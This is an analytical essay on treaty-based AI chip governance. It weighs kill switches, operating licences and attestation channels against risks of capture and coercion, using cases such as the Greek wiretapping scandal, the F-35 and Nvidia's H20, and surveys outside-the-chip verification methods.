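Reber states that Nvidia's chips have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. A backdoor is a way into a system that bypasses its normal protections. He argues that building one in would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Good security uses several layers of protection so that no single failure can bring down the system, but a kill switch creates a single point of failure. He also thinks a kill switch would reverse a sound policy. When researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in widely used processors, governments and industry worked together to remove them, and in his view the law rightly expects companies to fix vulnerabilities instead of creating them.

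The post lists uses of Nvidia's chips, including medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. It says a kill switch is like a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It rejects the comparison with a phone's find and remote-wipe features, because those are optional and the owner controls them.

Nvidia had a commercial reason to publish this, since it wanted to reassure Chinese customers and discourage American politicians from requiring new features. But its technical argument doesn't depend on that motive and deserves an answer.

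Supporters of location tracking answer, in *The Chip Security Act*, that a backdoor is by definition hidden and undocumented, whereas their software would be open about what it did and the chip's owner would control it. They add that data centres already manage chips remotely. Operators collect each chip's temperature and power use, and Nvidia itself sells remote attestation. Related mechanisms are also widespread in defence products, according to CNAS (2024).

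This is a good defence of location checks, but it works less well for a treaty's kill switch. The switch would be public and B's government would have agreed to it, so it would not be a secret backdoor, but disclosing that a master key exists does not protect the key. Existing remote management also mostly serves the chips' owner, who can turn it off, whereas a treaty's switch would have to work even when the owner wanted to disable it.

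Nvidia overlooks a single target that already exists, the manufacturer's signing key. Chips accept firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature, so *Near-Term Enforcement* gives the same warning about this key as about the regulator's. An override channel would add to this existing danger, and could add a lot, because a company can test new firmware on a few machines before installing it everywhere, while an order to stop would be meant to work on all of them at once.

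The example of medical scanners is a weaker objection to the treaty proposals. O'Gara and colleagues would apply the mechanisms only to powerful data-centre chips and exempt gaming chips, for example. They cite an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023. This limited scope would exclude the scanner itself, though a hospital might still send its images to a data centre for analysis.

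The same dispute resurfaced when members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. Within a week, a Washington Examiner opinion piece made the objection in its title, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). The single-target argument is weaker against that bill than against a treaty's chip licences, because each company would build and operate its own switch. An intruder who took over one company's switch would not automatically control the others.

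### What happened to earlier built-in access

Nvidia and other critics most often cite the example of the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed to encrypt telephone calls and the government introduced in 1993. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen to the calls. Privacy advocates and security experts objected, and few people ever used the chip. CSIS reports that European and Asian firms began to sell alternatives, which they promoted as private and independent.

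Reber says researchers found fundamental flaws in Clipper that malicious parties could have exploited. The best-known one, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze reported in 1994, let users keep the encryption while shutting the government out. Clipper is good evidence that customers avoid products with built-in government access and that such access may not work, but it is not an example of an enemy capturing the channel. Splitting the keys between two agencies did little to win trust, perhaps because both belonged to the same government.

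This kind of capture happened in Greece. Telephone exchanges often include lawful interception software, which lets the police listen to calls with legal permission. Ericsson had supplied such software in the exchanges of Vodafone's Greek mobile network. According to IT World Canada's *A case of wiretapping gone awry*, unknown programmers used it to listen to calls from just before the Athens Olympics in August 2004 until March 2005. The columnist concluded that malicious users can do anything that legitimate users can.

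The targets included the prime minister, the defence and foreign ministers, senior military and police officers, journalists and activists (*The Athens Affair*, IEEE Spectrum, 2007). The eavesdroppers bugged at least 100 prominent people besides the prime minister, including a US embassy employee, according to a passage from the same investigation quoted in Schneier's *Story of the Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (2007). When Vodafone Greece discovered the program, the chief executive ordered it removed, later explaining that the company had to react immediately. Removing it ended the eavesdropping but probably also alerted the eavesdroppers that they had been discovered.

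A similar breach happened in the United States on a larger scale. In November 2024 the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several telecommunications companies, stolen customers' call records, and intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some information about requests that American law enforcement had made under court orders. That information might have revealed to a foreign intelligence service which of its agents the FBI was watching. China denied involvement.

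The Greek and American intruders wanted information, so both cases are closer to the capture of an attestation channel than of a kill switch. They show that intruders can capture an access system built for a lawful purpose, even at well-resourced companies. In the Greek case, the capture went unnoticed for about seven months.

The closest precedent for remote shutdown is a 2010 warning about British smart meters. Britain planned to replace its 47 million electricity and gas meters with ones that suppliers could turn off remotely. Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria, computer scientists at Cambridge, called this a "strategic vulnerability" because hackers might be able to use it to switch off parts of the supply (The Register, 2010).

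The energy companies had wanted the feature so that they could move customers who didn't pay to prepayment tariffs without getting a court order, according to *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), the Light Blue Touchpaper post announcing the paper. The companies would gain from easier debt collection, while the whole country would bear the risk of a blackout. O'Gara and colleagues mention that a manufacturer could use a remote lock on AI chips to enforce its terms of service. If a manufacturer added such a lock and a treaty later came to depend on it, a similar mismatch could arise.

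Outsiders have captured built-in channels that reveal information. The evidence against stop functions is weaker because it rests more on reasoning about what an attacker could do than on past incidents. But the reasoning is simple, and a government would be unwise to wait for an incident before taking it seriously.

### Reducing the damage, at a price

If chips enforced agreed rules themselves, as in the FlexHEG proposals, and accepted no remote stop orders, a thief couldn't stop them by forging one. Someone would still need to update the rules, so the update channel would need guarding instead. A would also lose the ability to respond to a danger that the rules didn't anticipate.

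A delay gives people time to notice a mistake or a theft. With Petrie's licences, which last several days, B could challenge a wrongful refusal before its chips stopped. But a three-day wait would also give B just enough time to finish its forbidden 2.9-day training run.

Slowing chips down instead of stopping them, as Ma and Forzani propose, also limits the harm. If the hardware could never cut a chip's performance by more than 80 per cent, an attacker who captured the channel would leave B with at least the equivalent of 20,000 of its 100,000 chips. B could use this capacity for hospitals and air defence first. But the same limit would apply when A used the channel lawfully, so if B were cheating, it could use the remaining capacity for its forbidden run.

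Petrie also suggests separate keys for different batches of chips, which would limit what a thief could gain from one key. If B's declared chips had 20 keys instead of one, a stolen key would unlock only 5,000 chips. That is a great improvement, but 5,000 unlocked chips could still reach the training cap in 58 days, just as B's 5,000 hidden chips could. The benefit disappears if the authority keeps all 20 keys in the same place.

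The most common mitigation in proposals is to require approval from several parties. Its effect depends on whether they are approving an order to stop the chips or a licence to run them. If several parties must sign a stop order, a thief needs several keys to do any harm. If several parties must sign a licence, a thief still needs several keys to unlock the chips, but an attacker can stop them by disabling just one signer.

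Suppose that each year, each party has a 5 per cent chance of having its key stolen and a 5 per cent chance of an attack or accident that leaves it unable to sign for a long time. These figures are invented. The table shows the annual risk that someone unlocks the chips and the annual risk that the chips stop for lack of a licence.

| Signatures needed for a licence | Risk of unauthorised use | Risk of unwanted shutdown |
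|---|---|---|
| One party's | 5% | 5% |
| Both of two parties' | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Any two of three parties' | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Requiring two governments to sign would make theft much less likely to succeed but would almost double the risk of a shutdown. Adding a third party, with any two signatures enough, would cut that risk to 0.7 per cent. Theft would be somewhat more likely to succeed than under the two-government rule, but still much less likely than with a single signer. The calculation assumes that the failures are independent, which would be optimistic if all three parties bought the same equipment or faced the same intelligence service. The two rivals would also have to find a third party they both trust. Ansari notes that nobody has designed in detail a way for several countries to share the power to disable chips, and that what should happen when one signer doesn't respond is still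 an open question.

Open designs help outsiders find flaws before an attacker does, and O'Gara and colleagues think this openness would reassure AI developers that no hidden function was sending out data. But chip companies may worry that publication will expose their trade secrets or help people bypass the mechanism. O'Gara and colleagues propose publishing how the mechanism works but nothing else about the chip. That might not satisfy a rival government, since the unpublished parts could contain a hidden weakness.

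Petrie would also put several kinds of lock in each chip, some without cryptography, so that one discovery would not defeat them all. O'Gara and colleagues add that AI chips last only about three years, which limits the time attackers have to exploit a flaw before a corrected generation replaces them. But each government would then have more designs to check, and a flaw in any one lock might let an attacker stop the chip even if it didn't let them free it from the other locks.

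### What remains unproven against a state

A state might attack the channel to free its own chips from the treaty or to stop its rival's chips. Most of the published security work is about the first kind of attack. Petrie says that the locks must also not let anyone block legitimate use, steal data or interfere with calculations, but the detailed analysis mainly covers owners who try to unlock their chips.

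Even that problem, which is easier to study, is unsolved. Ansari quotes a 2024 RAND report, which found that the security features in Nvidia's H100 "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". RAND called for more research into whether such mechanisms could remain secure in an adversary's possession.

O'Gara and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after a workshop of hardware security, machine learning and policy researchers in August 2024. Engineers have developed many protections against tampering, but mostly for small, low-power devices such as smart cards. AI chips use hundreds of watts, so a protective case has to let the heat out. The workshop report recommends retesting existing components before relying on them, because a component that protects a treaty would attract much stronger attackers than one that protects a cloud customer's data.

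The complexity of a modern chip makes it harder for an attacker to find and alter the security circuits, but also harder for a defender to find an alteration made at the factory. Taking apart a sample of finished chips, as Petrie recommends, would help, because an alteration made to a whole production run would be present in any chip sampled from it, though the inspectors would still have to recognise it.

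Work published in 2026 clarified the problem but did not solve it. Ansari doubts that the small security blocks in Petrie's design leave enough room for the protections that makers of smart cards and payment terminals have found necessary.

Ansari proposes a less demanding standard of security. Against companies and criminals, the hardware should make cheating more expensive than compliance. Against a state, it should at least leave evidence that an inspector can find later. This is reasonable for verification, because A can respond to evidence of tampering even if it arrives late. It is much less reassuring for a kill switch, because if an enemy uses the channel to stop B's computers at the start of a war, B gains little from learning afterwards how the enemy did it.

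### Reports without a switch

Someone who takes over a channel used only for attestation could get information about B's chips. If the channel also has a shutdown function, they could also shut down the chips.

| What goes wrong | If the channel only reports | If it can also stop chips |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the controlling keys | The thief can forge reports | The thief can also stop chips or, with licences, unlock them |
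| An insider betrays the authority | Secrets leak, or false reports pass as true | Chips may also stop because renewals do |
| The mechanism has a flaw | Reports become unreliable or reveal too much | Many chips may also stop or escape control together |
| Honest chips appear to be cheating | The two countries argue and inspectors visit | Chips may stop before anyone has checked |

Losing information can still be serious. O'Gara and colleagues warn that leaked reports could help a competitor catch up, and that even the fear of leaks might push developers to work faster and less carefully. Stolen information can't be recovered, but wrongly stopped chips can restart once the authority regains control, if the keys survive. Theft may also go unnoticed for months, as it did in Greece, while a shutdown is obvious within minutes.

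B has more ways to limit the first kind of loss. It can agree to send A only a few facts, such as a chip's identity and whether a training run stayed below the cap, so that a thief who captured the channel would learn little more than A already knew. The reporting equipment could also be separate from the parts of the chip that run computations. O'Gara and colleagues note that the more of a chip a monitor can reach, the more an attacker who captures it can reach too. A shutdown function is hard to limit in this way because it only works if the chip depends on it.

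Even attestation alone would pose some risk to B's operations. If the reporting system can install firmware, an attacker might use it to disable the chip, even though nobody designed it as an off switch. B would therefore want the right to examine and delay any update, and A would want to know which version was running in the meantime. They could settle this by agreeing on how long B may keep using the old version. A disagreement over an update would then leave A with weaker evidence for a few weeks, while B's chips kept working.

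## Sovereignty: who may hold the key

Even perfect security against theft couldn't prevent the lawful holder of the keys to a country's AI chips from using them for its own purposes. The holder might stop a rival's chips to win a trade dispute, or refuse to stop its own when it should.

The key holder could be the company that made the chips, that company's government, the state where the chips run, an international body, or several governments acting together. The choice affects who could coerce whom and who could block a justified shutdown.

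### The maker and its government

The manufacturer would be the simplest choice to hold the key, since it already signs the chips' firmware. But it could use a stop function to pressure any customer, and it would be reluctant to use the function against one that paid well. Its own government could also overrule it, so a key held by Nvidia would in practice be available to Washington. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia can sell its H200 chip in China only to buyers Washington approves, of which there are ten so far. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, acknowledging that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

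Washington could then coerce any country that had bought the chips, and could block the shutdown of chips that American companies or armed forces used. It has already restricted foreigners' access to an AI model. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a 2026 order under export control law that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 for any purpose, because of worries that foreign adversaries could get round the model's safeguards. Asia Society thinks the order may have persuaded governments and companies elsewhere that they need AI that Washington can't withdraw, including Chinese open models.

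### China and the H20

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator demanded an explanation and supporting documents under China's laws on network security, data security and personal information. According to the Xinhua report in China Daily (2025), it did so because American lawmakers had called for "tracking and positioning" functions in exported chips, and American AI experts had disclosed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and "remote shutdown" was mature.

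Both grounds concern what Americans had said, not findings from an examination of the chip. Xinhua's English version describes the security risks as alleged, while the translation of the regulator's statement in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* presents them as established fact. Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (Fortune, 2025).

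Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Four smaller Chinese suppliers together held another 19 per cent of the market, so the five Chinese companies combined outsold Nvidia. The figures count chips, though, and an Nvidia chip may do more work than a Chinese one.

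Washington allowed sales of the more powerful H200 to China from January 2026, but Beijing restricted imports. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, had arrived under Chinese import licences granted case by case. By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

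It is hard to tell how much of this follows from the fear of a switch. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) attributes Nvidia's difficulties to American restrictions and Beijing's promotion of Chinese chips. AsiaOne attributes the stockpile to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on American technology. A suspected switch would add to that reluctance, but China had good commercial and strategic reasons to build its own chips anyway. The summons suggests that Beijing would reject a switch that only Americans controlled, but it is weaker evidence that the suspicion changed what China bought.

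### Allies and the F-35

America's allies have had similar worries about the F-35 fighter. In March 2025, after Washington abruptly cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, European newspapers revived a rumour that the United States could remotely disable F-35s it had sold abroad. Fortune (2025) reported fears that Washington might find similar ways to coerce buyers in a future war.

Officials denied that F-35s could be disabled remotely. Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, said he had no indication that this was possible. The Swiss defence department said that nobody could block its jets through their electronics, and that Switzerland needed no consent to use them in its own defence. On 18 March, the Pentagon's F-35 office said "There is no kill switch" in a statement that both Breaking Defense (2025) and Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies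 F35 Rumours* quote.

TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, which quotes the Belgian and Swiss statements, found no evidence of a switch either, but argues that Washington doesn't need one. The jets rely on American spare parts, on repairs to electronics that most buyers may not open, and on data files, prepared in the United States, that help pilots avoid enemy air defences. If a country lost this support, its jets would be much weaker, and before long it could hardly fly them at all.

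The United States has also shown that it will cut off an ally. In 2019 it expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying Russian air-defence missiles, and Turkey did not receive jets it had already paid for. Israel is the only operator that has negotiated the right to fly its F-35s outside the American computer network, use its own software and do its own major maintenance. Switzerland's defence department says it could be completely independent only if it developed every system and component at home, which it considers unrealistic.

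Some allies had second thoughts about buying the jet. Portugal's defence minister, Nuno Melo, said that "the predictability of our allies is a factor to be reckoned with", according to Fortune (2025). Canada began reviewing a $13 billion deal for 88 jets. American tariffs also contributed to these doubts. In August 2025, Canadian defence officials still argued strongly for buying all 88. The dispute is good evidence that friendly governments fear dependence on Washington, but weaker evidence that this fear determines what they buy.

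A kill switch in the F-35 would add fairly little to the power Washington already has over the jet's buyers, who rely on continued support to keep it flying. An AI chip needs much less from its maker once installed. An operating licence that a foreign government had to renew would therefore create a dependence that hardly exists today, and a refusal to renew it would take effect in days.

### The host state or an international body

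If each state held the keys to the chips on its own territory, no foreign government could use the keys to coerce it, but the state could still use them against its own citizens and companies. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) reply in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a determined government could already achieve much the same by allowing powerful chips to be sold only to licensed cloud companies and ordering those companies to watch their customers. That is true, though a key would be quicker and would need fewer people's cooperation. The bigger problem for a treaty is that a cheating state could block any shutdown of the chips on its territory.

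Some chips also run outside their owner's country. James reports that the American licence for each Chinese buyer is thought to cover up to 100,000 H200s, most of which must stay outside mainland China. If a third country hosted those chips and held the key, it could put pressure on the Chinese company that owned them, and Washington and Beijing could both put pressure on the host.

An international body would have less reason to misuse a switch, because it would have no AI programme of its own. But its officials would act on its members' instructions, so the voting rule would largely determine whom it could coerce and who could protect a cheat. Each member government would also need an agency competent to decide its vote, and Asia Society argues that neither the United States nor China has one. In Washington, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most experience of testing advanced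 models but no regulatory power, while the security agencies have the authority but less expertise. Beijing has no clearly empowered evaluator either. Whoever cast the American or Chinese vote might have only a day to judge evidence they didn't fully understand.

### Two rivals and one switch

Suppose a treaty gives countries A and B a switch that can stop B's chips. In one case, B is training a forbidden model and A wants to stop it. In another, B is complying with the treaty, but A wants to stop B's chips to win a tariff dispute. Country C, in the last row, is neutral.

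| Who must agree to stop B's chips | If B is cheating | If B is complying |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | B refuses and finishes the run | B refuses and its chips keep running |
| Either A or B | A stops the run | A stops legitimate work |
| Any two of A, B and C | C decides | C decides |

If rivals A and B must both agree before B's chips can be stopped, B can cheat and then veto the shutdown. If either may act alone, and the same rule applies to A's chips, each can harm the other by stopping its chips whenever it likes. No other voting rule for the two of them solves this, because A will vote to stop B's chips and B will vote against it whether or not B has cheated.

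An operating licence reverses the effects, because a refusal stops the chips instead of protecting them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so no single government could shut down another's chips. This would protect a small country as long as one major state supported it. But if B were one of the major states, it could sign its own licences while cheating. The rule would mainly restrain companies, criminals and countries without a major state's support.

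The paper also considers giving each group of states a switch that could disable much of the others' AI computing, partly to help countries that are behind. Those countries could threaten to use it unless the leaders slowed down or shared their technology. Such threats would be an intended use of the switch. This might be fairer than leaving the leaders unconstrained, but they would have little reason to sign unless they feared an uncontrolled race even more.

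### What a neutral vote can do

With a third vote, B can no longer protect itself by refusing, and A now needs C's vote to act. Barring B from voting in its own case would not change this.

Unlike the rivals' votes, C's can depend on the evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that C reaches the right answer nine times out of ten. Then 90 per cent of justified shutdowns go ahead, and so do 10 per cent of unjustified ones. With three neutral countries and any three of five votes deciding, A's and B's votes cancel out and two of the three neutrals settle the result. If each neutral is right nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the majority is right about 97 per cent of the time. In practice the figure could be lower, because the neutrals might all see the same misleading evidence or give in to the same threat.

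Each rival would also try to influence the neutral countries. A neutral country may still depend on A for its defence or on B for its exports, and its vote would decide every case on which the rivals disagreed. Unless it had its own access to the evidence, it would have to believe one of the rivals. It would also have to decide within a day or two.

More voters would also make new alliances possible. *International Security Applications* points out that if any two of three major powers can extend the chips' rules, two can collude and make demands of the third. A large enough majority could write rules that slow a type of chip or model used mainly by one country, or could force a leading developer to share its technology.

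The paper therefore predicts that major states will insist on a veto over new rules. A veto would protect each of them from the others, but new restrictions could pass only if the government least worried about the risk agreed. If these states could also veto shutdowns, a violator among them could again protect itself.

### Equal keys and unequal chips

Supporters of mutual channels can reply that China's complaint about the H20 doesn't apply to such channels. Export controls are one-sided, but under a mutual arrangement the same rules would cover American chips, and Beijing would also receive reports and hold keys. In the 2024 proposal by Petrie and colleagues, a chip's owner could also review everything the chip sent out.

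At least one Chinese scholar wants something similar for verification. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), of Tsinghua University's security studies centre, argues that American terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy that protect some firms and make export controls look respectable. But Dong also accepts that Washington can't rely on a promise that no outsider has checked. Dong therefore argues for continuous, independent and jointly designed verification, with cryptographic proofs that keep model weights and data private.

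This is quite close to the case for mutual attestation, and Dong thinks work on it should start before the two countries trust each other. But the essay proposes only tests and records. It is one academic's view and doesn't show that Beijing would accept a switch, even a mutual one.

Identical keys would not give the two countries equal power if A's companies designed nearly all the chips used in both. A would understand the circuits better and probably discover flaws first. It might also have hidden a command that only it knew. B's key to A's chips would work only if A had built the override mechanism honestly.

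*International Security Applications* suggests several remedies. The two countries could design the security system together from the start and justify every choice to each other. Alternatively, each chip could contain two security processors, one from each side, and lock if their outputs differed. This would stop A from secretly freeing its own chips, because B's processor would give a different output. But it would make a hidden shutdown easier, since either processor could lock the chip by giving a wrong output.

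Each side could also build the tamper-proof cases for the other's chips, and would have a strong incentive to build them well. The paper advises against having each side build the other's processors, because one side could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict the other's chips.

The paper also recommends distributing finished chips at random, so that nobody could tamper with a batch and then arrange to buy it. A lottery would also discourage A from sabotaging chips meant for B, since they might end up in A's own data centres. It would help less if every chip accepted a hidden command, because A could send the command only to B's chips. The H20 was not allocated at random, since Nvidia and Washington knew from the start which country would use it.

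As China turns to its own chips, it has less reason to fear a hidden American switch, but Washington would have to examine Chinese designs as closely as Beijing examined American ones. A country that could make its own chips could also leave the agreement gradually by making some without the channel. According to the paper, no single state had a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips in 2025. The H200, for example, is made in Taiwan.

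Even with trustworthy hardware, the two sides would have to decide what counts as equal power to stop each other's chips. Suppose country A has 500,000 declared chips and country B has 100,000. If each may stop 100,000 of the other's, B can lose everything while A keeps 400,000. If each may stop half, B keeps 50,000, which might be too few for its hospitals and banks but could still complete the forbidden run in less than six days. Equal harm would be fairer, but they would have to agree on how much each country depended on its chips, and both would have a reason to exaggerate.

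Third countries might dislike a mutual switch even more than an American one. CSIS expects some governments to look for neutral suppliers if American chips come with built-in controls, which could benefit companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel. A treaty that required the channel in every powerful chip would remove that option. *International Security Applications* suggests giving smaller states a joint vote. A joint vote would be better than no vote, but countries such as Portugal and Switzerland would need the agreement of many other governments to use it, and might still have to run chips that the two great powers could stop together.

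## What built-in channels miss, and checks made from outside the chip

However the keys are divided, they give a government no control over a chip that lacks the channel or one that its rival never declared. Treaty partners need another way to find such chips. If that requires a second system, it might also do much of what supporters of override channels expect the channels to do.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that wherever there is enough computing power to violate an agreement, it must be under control. They divide the job into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from violating the agreement, ensuring new chips enter monitored facilities, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden.

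Koopmanschap and Barten then compare eight proposals for international agreements. Four include kill switches and three include operating licences, and they count both as ways to control monitored chips, not to find hidden ones. Two proposals have no policy for finding hidden chips: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which includes operating licences, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, which includes a kill switch. A government that adopted either would know no more about its rival's hidden chips than country A knows about country B's 5,000.

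Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly confident that monitored chips can be shut down. If the chips are all in known buildings with inspectors present, the operator can, as a last resort, shut down a whole building by cutting its power from one point. But the operator may well answer to the government under suspicion. Koopmanschap and Barten leave aside sovereignty and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, so their confidence applies best when the host government wants to comply.

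They are also fairly confident about new chips, because so few companies can make the most advanced ones. Three firms make the fast memory these chips need, one Dutch company makes the most advanced lithography machines, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and in the worst case governments could halt production. Inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too, since Chinese suppliers together now outsell Nvidia in China.

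### Chips that nobody has declared

Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden chips to be the first task to fail as violations come to need less computing power. They rely on figures from Epoch AI, a research group that has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China, and the others belong to small known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

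That figure is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A million chips like those in the example could reach the training cap in about seven hours, although it is very unlikely that one owner has them all. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. The facilities Epoch has located hold only about 15 per cent of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

Satellites can find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive equipment outside. Electricity records are of limited use because cryptocurrency mines and metal smelters also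 draw a large, steady load.

One experimental classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore put the limit of reliable detection at roughly 10,000 H100s. They admit that this number depends on a single public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. It also applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state were hiding its sites, they could not rule out secret facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. B's 5,000 hidden chips would draw about 5 megawatts, so satellites might miss them even if B put them all in one building and did nothing to disguise it.

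How much this matters depends on the treaty's limit. Four of the eight proposals would ban training runs above a stated size, which ranges from 10^24 operations in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI to 10^27 in two others. B's hidden chips could reach the lower limit in less than six days but would need almost sixteen years to reach the higher one. Under a high limit, a lot of hidden chips could be tolerable at first. As training methods improved, governments would have to lower the limit to keep preventing equally dangerous models, and the same hidden chips would become a serious threat.

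Tracking new chips would do more to solve this problem than adding an override channel to them. If every new chip went into a monitored facility, inspectors would only need to search for hidden chips made before the treaty began, and these would gradually wear out.

### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on published research and 18 interviews with experts to describe six layers of verification. Their subject is large-scale computing, meaning thousands of chips that run for months. The layers are:

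- security features in the AI chips, which could record what the chips do;
- taps on the network cables, whose data inspectors compare with the declared work;
- sensors that measure power use, for example, combined with reruns of declared jobs;
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

Only the security features have to be built into the AI chip. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) similarly lists hardware as one of four kinds of mechanism, alongside software records that are hard to falsify and whistleblower protections.

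Baker and colleagues think that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would make up for one another's weaknesses. Suppose each layer had a one-in-three chance of catching a forbidden training run, independently of the others. At least one of the six layers would then catch it about 91 per cent of the time, compared with about 87 per cent for the five layers that aren't built into the chip. On these invented figures, A would lose very little by leaving out the built-in layer.

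However, the chances would not be fully independent, because a government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both the interviews and the whistleblower programme. The layers also differ in what they can detect. A network tap provides evidence only about the cable it is on, whereas a whistleblower or spy might reveal a data centre unknown to inspectors. Intelligence and human sources are therefore the main hope for finding B's 5,000 chips.

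These human sources also need the least preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers improve them substantially. They are less sure how well the human sources would work, because that depends largely on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A training run that needs hundreds of engineers is harder to keep secret than one that needs ten.

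### What a sensor can show

Some of the missing engineering is under way. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil outside a GPU, the most common type of AI chip, to measure the electric current it drew. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference, then fitted a statistical model to the idling and inference alone. The monitor therefore needed no examples of cheating, only a way to detect current that no longer looked like permitted work.

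The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. In a continuous test, Kimpson hid training by alternating it with declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That is impressive for a sensor that needs no help from the chip's manufacturer, but the same error rate on each of B's 100,000 declared chips would give A about 270,000 false alarms a day. A large training run would set off thousands of sensors at once, so A could probably ignore isolated alarms, though nobody has yet shown this in a full data centre. The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. If the operator corrupts that recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of trouble, so inspectors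 would want to supervise the recording.

Kimpson's monitor suits a treaty that bans all training on the monitored machines. A and B's cap is harder to check, because some training is legal and inspectors must work out how much the chips did. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, explains that checking that chips do only inference could support a global pause on training. Checking the training itself is probably harder, but would let some of it continue. Lui warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into inference-only verification.

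Cryptography might eventually replace some of the instruments. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system meant to let a company prove that a particular model produced a particular answer. The evidence is mathematical, so the verifier doesn't have to rely on a signature from the chip. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. The proofs would show that the declared answers came from the declared model, but would not show what else the machines had done.

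### Rerunning work in a place both sides accept

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues suggested that the two countries set up a data centre that both had verified, where computers could check declared work without revealing its code or data. Each country would also install special-purpose verification hardware in its own data centres.

Harack and colleagues rated several kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them immediately, and whether they could after five years of serious effort:

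| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Regulating computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Harack and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions. They assumed, for example, that developers could spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that a treaty might have to cover secret military work. Their "yes" for data centres is therefore quite encouraging, though it depends on governments making the effort. They found mobile devices in sensitive uses, especially weapons, much harder to verify, for both technical and political reasons. They are also less confident about verifying emergency agreements than ordinary rules for data centres. This should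 concern supporters of kill switches, because a shared switch would be most useful in an emergency.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 MIRI working paper by Cankaya, describes a system that doesn't require a chip both countries trust. Cankaya considers such a chip almost impossible to make. Researchers have shown that someone can alter a processor during manufacture in a way that is nearly undetectable even with an electron microscope. Taking sample chips apart, as Petrie recommends for built-in locks, might therefore not satisfy a suspicious government.

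In outline, Cankaya's system works like this:

1. Simple devices on the cables in and out of B's servers calculate fingerprints of all the data that pass, and send only the fingerprints to A.
2. B keeps the data, or keeps what it needs to reproduce them.
3. A later chooses some fingerprints at random, and B has to supply the matching data to an isolated group of computers inside its own facility.
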